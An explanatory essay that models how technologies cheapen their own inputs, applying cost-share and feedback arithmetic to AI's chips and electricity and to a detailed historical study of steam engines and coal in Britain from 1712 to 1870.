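# Technologies that cheapen their own inputs, and whether AI could do the same for chips and energy

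## How a technology can cheapen its own inputs, and how to measure the effect

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a coal-burning steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. The engine let miners reach coal that had been under water, so a better engine could make coal cheaper, and cheaper coal made every engine cheaper to run. Computers have similarly helped make chips cheaper since engineers began using them to lay out the circuits of new processors. Both are examples of an *input loop*, feedback in which a technology lowers the cost of something needed to make or run it.

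Input loops matter again because of AI. AI uses very large quantities of chips and electricity, and companies now use it to help design chips, run chip factories and plan power supply. If that makes computing cheaper, AI gets cheaper too, so developers can run more of it and use some of the extra to work on chips and power. It is easy to show that such a loop exists, but harder to measure its size. A feedback loop can add 3% to a technology's progress, or enough to make progress speed up year after year.

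A technology can act on its input through three channels. In the making channel, it does part of the work of producing the input, as Newcomen's pump did. In the design channel, it helps people find a better version of the input or a better process for producing it. Circuit-layout software is the standard example. In the demand channel, the technology's users buy so much of the input that producers gain experience and their costs fall. The fall usually follows a *learning curve*, in which unit cost drops by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This pattern is also called Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936.

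Some of these channels are easier to measure than others. The making channel is fairly easy to measure from costs, since a mine owner's accounts show what he spent on pumping. The design channel is harder to measure, because a firm pays for a design once and then uses it in every unit it sells, so a small outlay on software can bring a large fall in the price of chips. Measuring the demand channel requires knowing whose demand it was. Video game sales paid for much of the early development of graphics processors, which were later used to run AI. AI benefited from what chipmakers learned, but this was not an input loop for AI, because the demand came from video games.

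### What AI's inputs cost

AI has four main inputs: chips, electricity, the buildings that house and cool the chips, and researchers' labour. Chips, electricity and buildings together supply *compute*, the computing capacity developers use to train and run AI. The potential strength of a feedback loop through any of these inputs depends first on that input's share of AI's total cost.

*The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, as of May 2026. Epoch converts the upfront cost into a yearly one by spreading it over the life of each part and adding interest on the money tied up. Each dollar spent on servers works out to about 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building to about 13 cents, because servers need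 replacing sooner. Including operating costs, the total is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%.

The same Epoch AI model assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that draws on average 71% of its rated power, and 1.14 watts for the whole site for every watt that reaches the computing equipment (most of the difference is cooling). Over the 8,760 hours of a year, these assumptions give a power bill of about $0.59 billion, or 7% of the annual cost. Free electricity would therefore cut the cost of compute from such a site by 7%, compared with 60% for free servers.

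Electricity's 7% share changes little with the assumptions. Epoch AI finds that if computing equipment lasts only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and the same power bill is under 5% of it. If the equipment lasts seven years, the cost is $7 billion and the share about 8%. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives figures that imply a higher share. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, says a one-gigawatt data centre with a newer generation of Nvidia chips costs up to $47 billion to build, including about $32 billion for server racks, and $1.3 billion a year for electricity. If the site lasts six years and interest is ignored, the building cost is about $7.8 billion a year and electricity is a seventh of the total, still far less than hardware. But a gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 billion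 kilowatt-hours, so Liu's electricity figure implies either a price of nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour or a site that draws well over a gigawatt.

A more serious objection is that most analysts' cost models include the electricity a data centre uses but leave out the cost of power generation, transmission and the grid. Huang (2026), in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom*, reports this complaint from companies in the supply chain. Adding all of these costs would count some of them twice, since customers already pay for existing plants and lines through their tariff. But some of the cost of new capacity falls on the data centre's own construction budget. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and the associated power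 infrastructure. The true share of energy is therefore probably above 7%, by an amount that depends on how much of that last third one assigns to power, though only a very generous assignment would bring it near the share of chips.

An input can be essential even when it is a small share of cost. A data centre without a grid connection produces nothing, however cheap electricity is. Because power is a small share of their costs, buyers can afford to pay far more for it before they give up. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that operators who are prepared to pay for the chips will probably manage to pay for the electricity. AI that helped to build power plants faster might therefore have a large effect on the *quantity* of compute while barely changing its price. The price model below misses this effect on quantity, so one has to look for it separately.

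Compute is in turn only part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Compute was therefore 57% of expenses, or a little under two-thirds without the donation charges. Some of this reflects a tight market, because Anthropic had to buy part of its compute under short-term commitments, which it describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts.

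The figures for 2025 are similar. Epoch AI breaks down spending at three developers. It puts compute at 70% of Anthropic's spending, but calls the Anthropic numbers somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports of year-end projections. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts before going public in January 2026. Compute made up 57% of expenses at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, while staff made up 15% and 23%, respectively. If developers' spending on compute divides up roughly as the cost of a data centre does, servers make up 35 to 40% of the cost of AI, and electricity 4 or 5%.

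Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. An AI system that improved only processor design would leave most of those costs unchanged, unless the better processor also got more work out of each unit of memory. The price of a server also includes the profit margins of every company involved in making it, so a saving in the factory lowers costs for AI developers only if competition forces those companies to pass it on.

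### The price model

Suppose a technology has the price p and its input has the price q, each measured against its starting level, so that both begin at 1. Two equations describe the loop:

ln p = −a + s ln q

ln q = m ln p

The first equation gives the change in the technology's price. In it, a is an improvement from outside the loop, such as a better valve for a steam engine or a better training method for AI, and s is the input's share of the technology's cost. With s = 0.6, a 1% fall in the price of the input takes about 0.6% off the price of the technology. In the second equation, m is the *own-use share*, the share of the input's production cost that its producers spend on the technology. If steam power makes up 5% of a mine's costs, a 1% fall in the cost of steam power takes 0.05% off the cost of coal. Logarithms turn percentage changes into sums. An improvement that halves the price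 has a = 0.69.

Put the second equation into the first and it becomes ln p = −a + sm ln p. Collecting the terms in ln p gives

ln p = −a / (1 − sm)

An improvement of size a therefore lowers ln p by a/(1 − sm), compared with a if there were no loop. The product sm is the *loop gain*. Adding up the rounds of the loop gives the same result. The improvement first lowers the log price by a. The cheaper technology then makes its input cheaper, which lowers the log price by a further sm times a. The next round lowers it by (sm)² times a, and so on. As long as the gain is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the sum converges to a/(1 − sm).

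Two invented examples show how much the effect can vary. Suppose first that s = 0.6, which matches the share of servers in the cost of compute, and that chipmakers spend 5% of their costs on AI, so m = 0.05. The loop gain is 0.03, and the loop multiplies every improvement by 1/0.97, or 1.03. An advance that would have cut the price to 50% of its old level now cuts it to 49%. Now suppose that AI had replaced most of the labour in chipmaking, including labour at the suppliers of its machines and materials, and that AI made up half the cost of a chip. Then m = 0.5, the gain is 0.3, and the multiplier is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The same advance cuts the price to 37%.

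This is a large effect, but it leaves the rate of decline constant. If a technology's price would have halved every two years without the loop, a steady multiplier of 1.43 makes it halve every 1.4 years. The decline accelerates only while m is rising. Since s and m are both shares of a cost, their product cannot exceed one. A loop that only makes the input cheaper to produce, with methods otherwise unchanged, therefore speeds up the decline but cannot cause runaway acceleration by itself.

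This amplifier also appears in economists' models of whole economies. In the 1930s, Wassily Leontief built the first input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He used them to calculate how much all industries must produce, directly and indirectly, to deliver one more unit of a final good. For two industries that buy only from each other, in the proportions s and m, his method gives the same factor, 1/(1 − sm). In 1978, Charles Hulten showed that, to a first approximation, a 1% productivity gain in one industry raises the whole economy's productivity by 1% times the ratio of that industry's sales to national income. These ratios sum to more than one because firms sell to one another as well as to consumers, so a gain early in the supply chain counts again further along.

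Charles Jones later used the same arithmetic to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. When intermediate goods make up about half of the value of gross output, the multiplier for the economy is 1/(1 − 0.5), or two. In his example, which is nearly an input loop, inefficient power stations make electricity expensive, which holds back banking and construction, and weak banks and builders make it harder to finance and build new dams. Jones's multiplier of two counts every such path through the economy, and the path from one technology to one input and back is a small part of that total. This is a reason to expect small gains from most single loops. It is also a reason to count indirect purchases when measuring m, because a chipmaker may buy little AI itself but depend on suppliers that use a lot of it.

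The demand channel fits the same formula if m is defined more broadly as the percentage fall in the input's price that follows a 1% fall in the technology's price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1% cut in the price of AI raises purchases of chips by 1.5%, and that each doubling of cumulative chip production lowers chip costs by 20%. Each 1% increase in cumulative production then lowers costs by about 0.32%, so once cumulative production has grown in proportion to purchases, m is 1.5 times 0.32, or 0.48. That is close to the value for a chip industry that spends half its costs on AI. Under this broader definition, m is no longer a share and could in principle exceed one. But cumulative production builds up slowly, and in the meantime a surge in demand can push prices up because chip factories take years to build.

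### Why the gain shrinks

In the two equations, s and m are constants, which is accurate for small price changes. For large changes, the accuracy depends on how easily producers can swap one input for another.

Suppose the chipmaker that spends half its budget on AI needs AI and everything else (machines, chemicals, clean rooms) in fixed proportions. Out of every $100, it spends $50 on AI and $50 on the rest. If the price of AI falls to a tenth, it spends $5 on AI and still $50 on the rest, so AI's share of its costs drops from 50% to 9%. With s held at 0.6, the loop gain falls from 0.3 to 0.055 and the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.06. The loop weakens because AI is now a much smaller part of the cost of chips. The value of s can fall in the same way if chips get much cheaper while researchers' salaries do not, because chips then make up a smaller share of AI's costs.

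Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift toward an input when it gets cheaper relative to the others. If the elasticity is below one, the inputs are poor substitutes, and the one that gets cheaper takes a falling share of spending. If it is exactly one, the shares stay constant and the log formula holds for changes of any size. If it is above one, the cheaper input takes a rising share, and the gain grows as the technology improves.

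So the prospects of an input loop depend heavily on what else goes into the input and whether the technology can replace it. This is more complicated for AI than it was for steam, because AI keeps becoming able to do more tasks. Each new task that a chipmaker hands over to AI raises m, while each fall in the price of AI lowers m as long as the remaining tasks need something else. A measurement of m is therefore a poor guide to its value ten years later, which could be higher or lower.

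### When the technology does the research

In the price model, the improvement a comes from outside the model. In the stronger claims about AI, AI itself finds the improvements. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes three such feedback loops, one through software and two through hardware. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design for better chips, which then run more or better AI. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build and run the factories and supply chains that make more chips.

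The key quantity for the chip technology loop is the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If chip performance rises eightfold (three doublings) while cumulative research doubles, r is 3.

If the technology does all of its own research, and the amount of research per year rises in proportion to its performance, progress accelerates when r exceeds one. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much research as the one before, but the technology has meanwhile become 2^r times as good and works that much faster. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. With r = 0.5, that is 1.41 times as long, so progress slows. With r = 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, and with r = 2, each takes half as long as the last. Forethought states the test in almost the same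 terms, saying that doubling the inputs must more than double the output.

Cost shares don't limit this loop, because the same design can be used for one chip or a million, so the savings can be any multiple of what the research cost. For computing hardware, Forethought puts r at about 5 historically, but warns that the figure is lower if only cognitive work is counted and laboratories are left out.

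The derivation assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that a 1% improvement in AI raises the useful research done per year by only φ percent, where φ lies between 0 (AI is no help) and 1 (AI does all of it), while people and laboratories supply a fixed amount of the rest. The same steps then show that progress accelerates if rφ > 1. With invented values of r = 3 and φ = 0.2, rφ is 0.6, and progress slows down unless people keep adding more research of their own. At φ = 0.5, rφ is 1.5 and progress accelerates. Much of the disagreement over AI and chip design is about the size of φ, which depends on how much experiments, test runs in a *fab* (a factory that makes computer chips) and engineers' know-how would hold research back even if thinking became almost free. High historical returns cannot settle this, because the numbers of researchers and laboratories grew along with the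 computers over that period.

### When the technology builds more of itself

The chip production loop could grow without any new ideas. If robots and chips can build robots and chip factories, twice as many of them can build twice as much. Let k be the amount of new productive capital that one unit of capital produces in a year, with all output reinvested. If new capital started producing immediately, the capital stock would grow at rate k.

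It never does go to work at once. A fab takes years to build and equip, and its output today comes from plants that somebody started some time ago. The *lag*, L, is the time between an improvement and the moment its effect returns as cheaper or more plentiful input; for capital, it is the time from making the parts of a factory to running the factory. The capital that comes into use this year is then whatever the stock of L years ago was able to make. If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller at that time by the factor e^(−gL), and so

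g = k e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, we solve for it by trial and error. If k is 1 per year and the lag L is half a year, g is about 0.70 and the capital stock doubles in nearly twelve months. Without a lag, it would double in a little over eight months. If L is three years, which is closer to the lag in the chip industry, g falls to 0.35 and the capital stock takes two years to double.

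A long lag also greatly reduces the benefit of making capital more productive. With no lag, raising k tenfold, from 1 to 10, makes growth ten times as fast. With a lag of three years, it raises growth from 0.35 to 0.83, which is less than two and a half times as fast. This is because the faster the stock grows, the smaller it was, relative to its current size, when the capital now coming into use had to be made. Shortening the time to build a fab could therefore be worth more than a large gain in what the fab produces.

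The equation leaves out anything the loop does not produce. People still build and staff fabs. If their number does not grow, or if ore or suitable sites run short, doubling the robots no longer doubles the output. Forethought sets resource limits aside at first, then argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. Without such limits, the fastest an economy or industry can grow by reinvesting all its output is its *self-reproduction rate*, which researchers have estimated from national input-output tables.

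### Gain, lag and ceiling

Lags vary widely between the loops that involve AI. Forethought puts the lag of the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip technology takes many months to yield more compute, since manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then produce a stock of chips. New fabs take years to build. Lags also vary widely within chip technology. A factory can often start on a new chip design without delay, but a better lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, has to be built and installed first. These lags could shrink if AI finds quicker ways to build, so they are a better guide to how a loop would start than to how it would end.

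In the price model, the lag determines how soon each round of savings arrives. With a gain of 0.3, the first two rounds provide about nine-tenths of the additional saving. They take six months if each round takes three months, but six years if each takes three years. In six years, the technology may have changed so much that s and m no longer apply.

The *ceiling* is the physical or economic limit beyond which the loop brings no further gain. Physical ceilings for computing are very high. Forethought roughly estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with current manufacturing methods, and about a million-fold before they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using the energy that people could capture on Earth. A loop that starts slowly would therefore have plenty of room to speed up.

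Economic ceilings can be much lower. Electricity makes up 7% of the data centre's costs, or somewhat more with the grid included, so AI cannot lower the price of compute by more than that share through improvements to the power industry. It might still increase the amount of compute that anyone can plug in. A mine pump reaches its ceiling once the mine is dry, because an even better pump can then save only what the owner was spending on pumping.

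Measuring the effect in a particular case therefore requires estimates of the gain, the lag and the ceiling. The gain is the product of two cost shares found in account books or, where the technology does research, is calculated from r and φ. The lag is the time between an improvement appearing and the input getting cheaper because of it. Estimating the ceiling requires some physics and the part of the cost that the technology cannot reduce.

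## Steam engines and coal in Britain, 1712 to 1870

British mine owners left enough leases, accounts and price lists for historians to measure the feedback between steam and coal. Between the 1740s and the 1860s, annual output from the coalfields of north-east England grew twelvefold, but the inflation-adjusted price at the pithead did not fall. Historians still disagree about whether steam pumps did little to reduce the cost of coal or prevented it from rising steeply.

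### The engine at the pit

Water seeps into most mines, and below a certain depth miners have to lift it out. Before Newcomen, owners dug drainage tunnels where the land sloped away, or used horses to wind up buckets. In Newcomen's engine, a piston in an upright cylinder hung from one end of a rocking beam, and the mine's pump rods hung from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam from a boiler filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, lifting the rods and a load of water.

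In Newcomen's engine, the jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. *The Triumvirate* (2021), an essay on coal, iron and steam, attributes the engine's huge coal consumption to this reheating. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) explains that the engine paid only where fuel was practically free, as at a coal mine, or where the mine's ore was valuable enough to cover the fuel bill, as in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall. At a coal mine, the fuel did not have to be transported, and the boilers could burn small coal that customers did not want. Carriage often cost several times the pithead price, according to *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen, 2023), so the same engine would have been far more expensive to run in a distant town.

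James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot. After Watt's patents expired in 1800, Cornish engineers used steam at higher pressure and cut off the supply early in the stroke, letting the steam already in the cylinder expand and push the piston the rest of the way. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton found an average duty of about 5.6 million for engines around Newcastle. Watt's engines reached more than 20 million, and by 1840 the average Cornish engine reached more than 50 million. The coal needed for a given amount of pumping had fallen by about nine-tenths in seventy years.

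Coal mines were slow to share in this saving. Cheap coal had made the early engines worth building, but it also weakened the incentive to improve them. Colliery owners paid almost nothing for fuel, so they had little reason to pay extra for an efficient engine, and many kept Newcomen engines running long after Watt introduced his. Engineers worked hardest to save coal in Cornwall, which had none and had to bring it in by sea.

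### A century of pithead prices

The most detailed attempt to measure how the cost of coal changed is *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, an earlier draft of a paper that the economic historians Clark and Jacks published in 2007. They gathered coal prices from colliery archives and printed sources, adjusted them for differences in quality, and compared them with the prices of everything a mine had to buy. Dividing the index of input costs by the index of coal prices gives an estimate of *total factor productivity*, or output per unit of all inputs combined. If wages, timber and iron double in price but coal rises by less, mining methods have improved.

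This calculation depends on how a mine divided its spending. Clark and Jacks assume that 42% went to mining labour, 20% to capital, 18% to craftsmen and supplies, 9% to rent for the landowner and 5% to fodder for horses. The remaining 6% was coal, burned by the pumping engines or given to the miners as part of their pay. Their results for selected decades follow.

| Decade | Pithead price (shillings per ton) | Input costs (1860s = 100) | Productivity (1860s = 100) |
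|---|---|---|---|
| 1740s | 4.68 | 40.7 | 93.2 |
| 1760s | 6.15 | 48.4 | 84.4 |
| 1790s | 6.70 | 60.7 | 97.1 |
| 1810s | 10.80 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| 1840s | 8.48 | 86.7 | 109.5 |
| 1860s | 10.72 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The pithead price of coal more than doubled from the 1740s to the 1860s, while prices in general rose by 57%, so the real price rose by nearly half. Input costs rose slightly more than the price of coal, which implies a small gain in productivity. Clark and Jacks put the gain at about 10% between the 1760s and the 1860s, or 0.10% a year. Their figures for those two decades imply 18%, or 0.17% a year, but the gain from the 1740s to the 1860s is only 7%. All of these work out to annual rates well below the 3.1% they report for cotton textiles, 0.9% for iron and steel, and 0.55% for the economy as a whole. They calculate that if mining had made no progress, national output in the 1860s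 would have been 0.2% smaller.

Coal became much cheaper for people who lived far from the mines. In 1860s prices, a ton of coal in London fell from about 36 shillings in the 1740s to 21 shillings by the 1860s. Clark and Jacks attribute the fall to cheaper shipping and distribution and to lower taxes, not to cheaper mining. The published version, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007), starts in 1700 and also concludes that output grew mainly because demand did.

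The pithead series may understate progress. In 1770 mine owners on the rivers Tyne and Wear formed a cartel, the Limitation of the Vend, to raise the price of coal bound for London. Allen estimates, by comparing that price with what local buyers paid, that the owners made an extra 3.2 shillings per ton in 1795 and 6.6 shillings in 1842. Some prices in the Clark and Jacks series come from the port of Newcastle, where this margin would show up as a higher cost of coal.

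Allen estimates that the price of coal at the mine rose only from 4.8 shillings in 1795 to 5.2 in 1842, while input costs rose by 43%. If accurate, these estimates would mean that productivity grew by about 0.6% a year, compared with about 0.2% in the other series. Allen does not draw this conclusion, and says he does not dispute the finding of slow growth in mining. He also has few local prices, and the coal may not have been of the same quality. Clark and Jacks cite several studies that judged the cartel largely a failure. Still, the uncertainty is larger than the growth rate being measured.

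### Mining without pumps

Miners take the easiest coal first, and later coal lies deeper, in thinner or wetter seams. This depletion raises the cost of coal, while better methods lower it, and the observed cost reflects both. A flat cost shows that the two effects were about equal, but not how large they were. Both may have been close to zero, or depletion alone might have tripled the cost while engines, better ventilation and stronger winding gear cut it to a third of what it would otherwise have been.

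Michael Flinn, who wrote a standard history of the coal industry, took the second view and credited the steady price to "an unceasing flow of technical advances". Edward Wrigley and Kenneth Pomeranz also put coal at the centre of Britain's industrialisation, and Pomeranz stresses the technical skill needed to reach it. On this reading, the steam pump was a great success because it kept the price of coal from rising.

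Clark and Jacks agree that prices and output alone are not enough to decide between the two views, so they turned to the rents that mining companies paid to landowners. A landowner with a shallow, easily worked seam could lease it now or wait. If the next seams were going to cost much more to work, the price of coal would have to rise, and so would the rent on an easy seam. An owner who expected that rent to grow faster than money lent on a mortgage would do best to wait. So if costs had been rising steeply, owners would have leased their easy seams only for a high rent.

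They simulated a coalfield of this kind, with costs that rose steeply as coal was mined and a return of 4.5% on other investments. In the simulation, rents in the 1740s were 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42% of the pithead price. Actual rents in that decade averaged about a third of a shilling. In their sample of more than 200 leases from the 1730s to the 1860s, rents averaged about a tenth of the pithead price, and none reached 30%. They also point out that a group of leading owners, the Grand Allies, paid £300 a year for 42 years to keep a colliery near the Tyne closed. These payments would have been unnecessary if the colliery's owner stood to get rich by waiting.

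This test is fairly good evidence that landowners in the north-east did not expect coal to become scarce, but much weaker evidence about how much mining needed the steam pump. By the 1740s Newcomen's engine was about thirty years old and well known to every colliery manager in the region. Deeper seams may have looked hardly more expensive than shallow ones because everyone assumed an engine would drain them. Rents also reflect the price that owners expected, including any improvements they foresaw, so a landowner who was confident that engineers would keep up with depletion would have leased just as cheaply as one who expected no depletion. The test is therefore better evidence of how much mining needed the improvements made after 1740 than of how much it needed the original engine. The published version starts the series in 1700, which helps a little, but collieries adopted the engine gradually,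 so no single date separates the periods before and after it.

The people who had to decide whether to open a seam left more direct evidence. *The First Knowledge Economy* quotes a colliery manager's report on a seam of very good coal that was "not winnable, without a fire engine". It also quotes an 85-year-old miner who recalled in 1749 that, in earlier days, the only way to reach the coal in one mine had been to draw the water with horses, "coals not being so valuable then as now". Another old man said that horses would have cost too much. These accounts show that some seams needed an engine, but the first miner's remark gives some support to the other side, because he thought the mine had become worth draining partly because the price of coal had risen.

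Suppose, to use invented numbers, that steam pumping, including the engine and its attendants, made up 10% of a mine's costs, and that pumping the same water with horses would have cost five times as much. Without engines, coal from that mine would have cost 40% more to produce. In practice, the owner would probably have abandoned the wet mine and dug somewhere drier, so the price could have risen only to the cost of coal from the next dry seam. To estimate the actual effect, historians would need to know how many dry seams were left and what they would have cost to mine, which they cannot work out from pithead prices or rents.

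The blog essay *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* objects that better technique may have offset the exhaustion of the easiest reserves, which would explain why measured productivity grew slowly. It also uses Wrigley's figures to show that English coal use grew at roughly 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, with no obvious change in the rate after 1712. The pump may have allowed this growth to continue, but it did not speed it up.

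### The size of the loop

The loop gain is coal's share of the cost of steam power multiplied by steam power's share of the cost of coal. At a colliery, this product equals the share of mining cost spent on coal for the engines, which is easier to find than either of the two shares. For example, if engine coal is 6% of mining cost and coal is half the cost of running an engine, then steam power is 12% of mining cost, and the gain is half of 12%, or 6%. If coal were three-quarters of the cost of running the engine, steam power would be 8% of mining cost, and the gain would still be 6%.

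With the cost shares from Clark and Jacks, the loop gain was therefore at most about 0.06. That figure errs on the high side because it counts the miners' household coal as engine fuel and values small coal at the price of coal that customers wanted. It assumes that engines affected the cost of mining only through pumping. A gain of 0.06 multiplies any improvement in steam power by 1.06, so an advance that would otherwise have cut the cost of steam power by 50% cuts it by 52%. The highest share in their sources, 7.8% for the north-east in 1800–1830, raises the multiplier to 1.08, and the 3.7% that a trade journal reported in 1871 lowers it to 1.04.

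Even this overstates the effect for engines far from the mines. The pithead price of coal made up only a fifth of the London price in the 1740s and about half in the 1860s, so a percentage cut at the pit lowered the London price by a smaller percentage. The feedback from better engines to cheaper coal was also limited at the mine itself, since an engine that needed no fuel would have saved the owner only 6% of his costs, plus whatever he spent on boilers and stokers.

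These calculations cover small improvements to engines that the mines already had. The benefit of having an engine at all could still be very large, since a wet mine may spend only 10% of its budget on pumping and yet produce nothing without it. But that benefit came once, when the owner installed the engine, and did not repeat and grow with each round of the feedback loop between coal and engines.

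The demand channel was probably weak too, because coal producers seem to have learned slowly from experience. If output from the north-east grew at a steady pace, cumulative production rose about tenfold between the 1740s and the 1860s, or a little over three doublings. Productivity rose 7% over that period, or about 2% per doubling. Depletion may have hidden faster learning, but the price buyers paid reflected both. Steam engines also accounted for little of the demand for coal during most of the eighteenth century. *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800, with most of the rest used to heat homes, boil brine, fire bricks and smelt metal.

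### Iron and railways

Steam could also cheapen coal indirectly, by making iron cheaper. During the eighteenth century ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, which they made from coal, and used steam engines to blow air into their furnaces. Mines bought iron for pumps, engines and rails. Bar iron fell from 1.47 pence a pound in the 1740s to 0.73 pence in the 1860s in the price series that Clark and Jacks use, while the cost of mining inputs as a whole rose almost two and a half times.

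Iron, however, was a small part of a mine's costs. Clark and Jacks put iron bought as supplies at 2% of costs, and iron at a tenth of the cost of capital goods, which adds another 2%. If iron prices had risen as fast as other prices, coal would have cost roughly 6% more to mine by the 1860s. Only part of this saving came from the feedback, because much of the fall in iron prices was due to new processes, such as Henry Cort's method of refining pig iron in a coal-fired furnace. Even if coal made up half the cost of iron, the loop from coal to iron and back to coal had a gain of only about 0.02.

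Railways did more to lower the price of coal, because transport made up so much of it. Collieries had used horse-drawn wagons on rails since the seventeenth century, engineers built many early locomotives for them, and the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 chiefly to carry coal. The coal trade thus paid for railways, which burned coal, ran on iron smelted with coal, and carried coal to new customers.

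Allen estimated transport costs by finding the charges per kilometre by sea, river, canal and road that best explained the differences in coal prices among dozens of English towns in 1695, 1795 and 1842. In 1842, moving coal cost an average of about 0.18 shillings per ton-kilometre by wagon and 0.14 by canal. Railways could move freight for as little as 0.075 shillings. When railways began to compete with canals in the 1840s, canal companies had to cut their charges sharply to keep their traffic.

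But most of the progress in carrying coal had come earlier and without steam. Allen finds that productivity in coal transport grew by 0.7% a year between 1695 and 1842, with sea transport improving by 0.9% a year and roads by 0.4%. These gains came overwhelmingly from sailing ships, better roads and canals with horse-drawn barges. In 1831 Parliament also abolished London's coal tax, which Allen puts at about 7 shillings a ton in the 1790s. For most of the period in which London's coal price halved, steam was not the technology responsible.

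Railways also helped to break the cartel, which was close to its end in 1842. By then the owners' extra margin on London coal was 6.6 shillings, more than the 5.2 shilling price at the mine. Ending the cartel therefore saved a London buyer more than free coal at the pithead would have with the cartel still in place. A measure of technical progress in mining would not capture this saving.

### Steam in the national accounts

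The small loop gain is consistent with other research finding that steam contributed little to British growth before the railways. Economic historians often measure this contribution by the *social saving*, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best method, such as water wheels or windmills. Bottomley reports that G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated the social saving from all stationary steam engines in Britain in 1800 at 0.2% of national income. Von Tunzelmann's estimate for Watt's improvements alone was 0.1%.

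Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, uses growth accounting, which also counts investment in engines and railways. He finds that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in any period between 1760 and 1830. From 1830 to 1860 it added 0.24 points a year. Railways accounted for almost all of this, mostly through the amount of capital invested in them. Steam power in use grew from about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. Engines hardly became cheaper between 1800 and about 1840, but the price of steam power then fell by about half by the mid-1850s. Steam's largest effects on productivity came nearly 150 years after Newcomen's engine.

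Bottomley thinks this work has underrated steam. Earlier estimates relied heavily on government factory surveys, so he made his own list of stationary engines in Suffolk, a farming county with no mines. He found almost three times the 1,792 horsepower that the official survey of 1870 had recorded in use there. Scaling up from Suffolk, he puts Britain and Ireland's total capacity in 1870 at about 3.3 million horsepower, 60% above the previous figure. One county is weak evidence for a national total, but Suffolk's survey was more complete than most, so the undercount elsewhere may well have been worse. He also argues that social savings are calculated as if some other source of power were always available, when for many jobs only steam would do.

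That last objection applies especially to a deep, wet mine. But the new total makes the loop look smaller relative to steam as a whole, because the estimate for coal mines stays at 500,000 horsepower and their share falls from 24% to 15%. Most of the additional engines drove factory machines or ground corn, and they affected the price of coal only through how much they burned.

Coal may still have mattered a great deal. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) studied the sizes of European cities between 1300 and 1900 and found that those near coalfields grew substantially faster than others after 1750, but not before. An input can shape a whole economy in this way without getting cheaper and without help from the technology that uses it.

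### Jevons and the limit to cheap coal

*The Coal Question* (1865), by the economist William Stanley Jevons, is the classic account of how coal, steam and iron each increased the use of the others. Jevons described how the needs of coal mines led to both the steam engine and the railway, and how each then enlarged the market for coal. Cheap coal made iron cheap, and cheap iron went into more engines, ships and railways, all of which burned coal. Jevons was more interested in how fast this used up coal than in whether it made coal cheaper.

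Jevons argued that more efficient engines would increase Britain's total coal consumption, because they would be cheaper to run and people would find more uses for them. Many of his contemporaries had hoped such engines would make the coal last longer. He pointed out that Thomas Savery's steam pump, which came before Newcomen's, consumed practically no coal in total, because it was so wasteful that hardly anyone could afford to run it. His best statistical example was the Scottish iron industry, which cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while its total coal consumption rose tenfold.

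Economists now call this the *rebound effect*. Total fuel consumption rises after a saving in fuel only if demand for the final product grows by more than the saving. Scottish iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold, and fuel economy was only one of the causes. The furnaces that saved coal also let ironmasters use a local ore previously of little value, and the railways were buying large amounts of iron. Jevons was right that greater efficiency can increase the use of a resource, but his example does not show that it always will.

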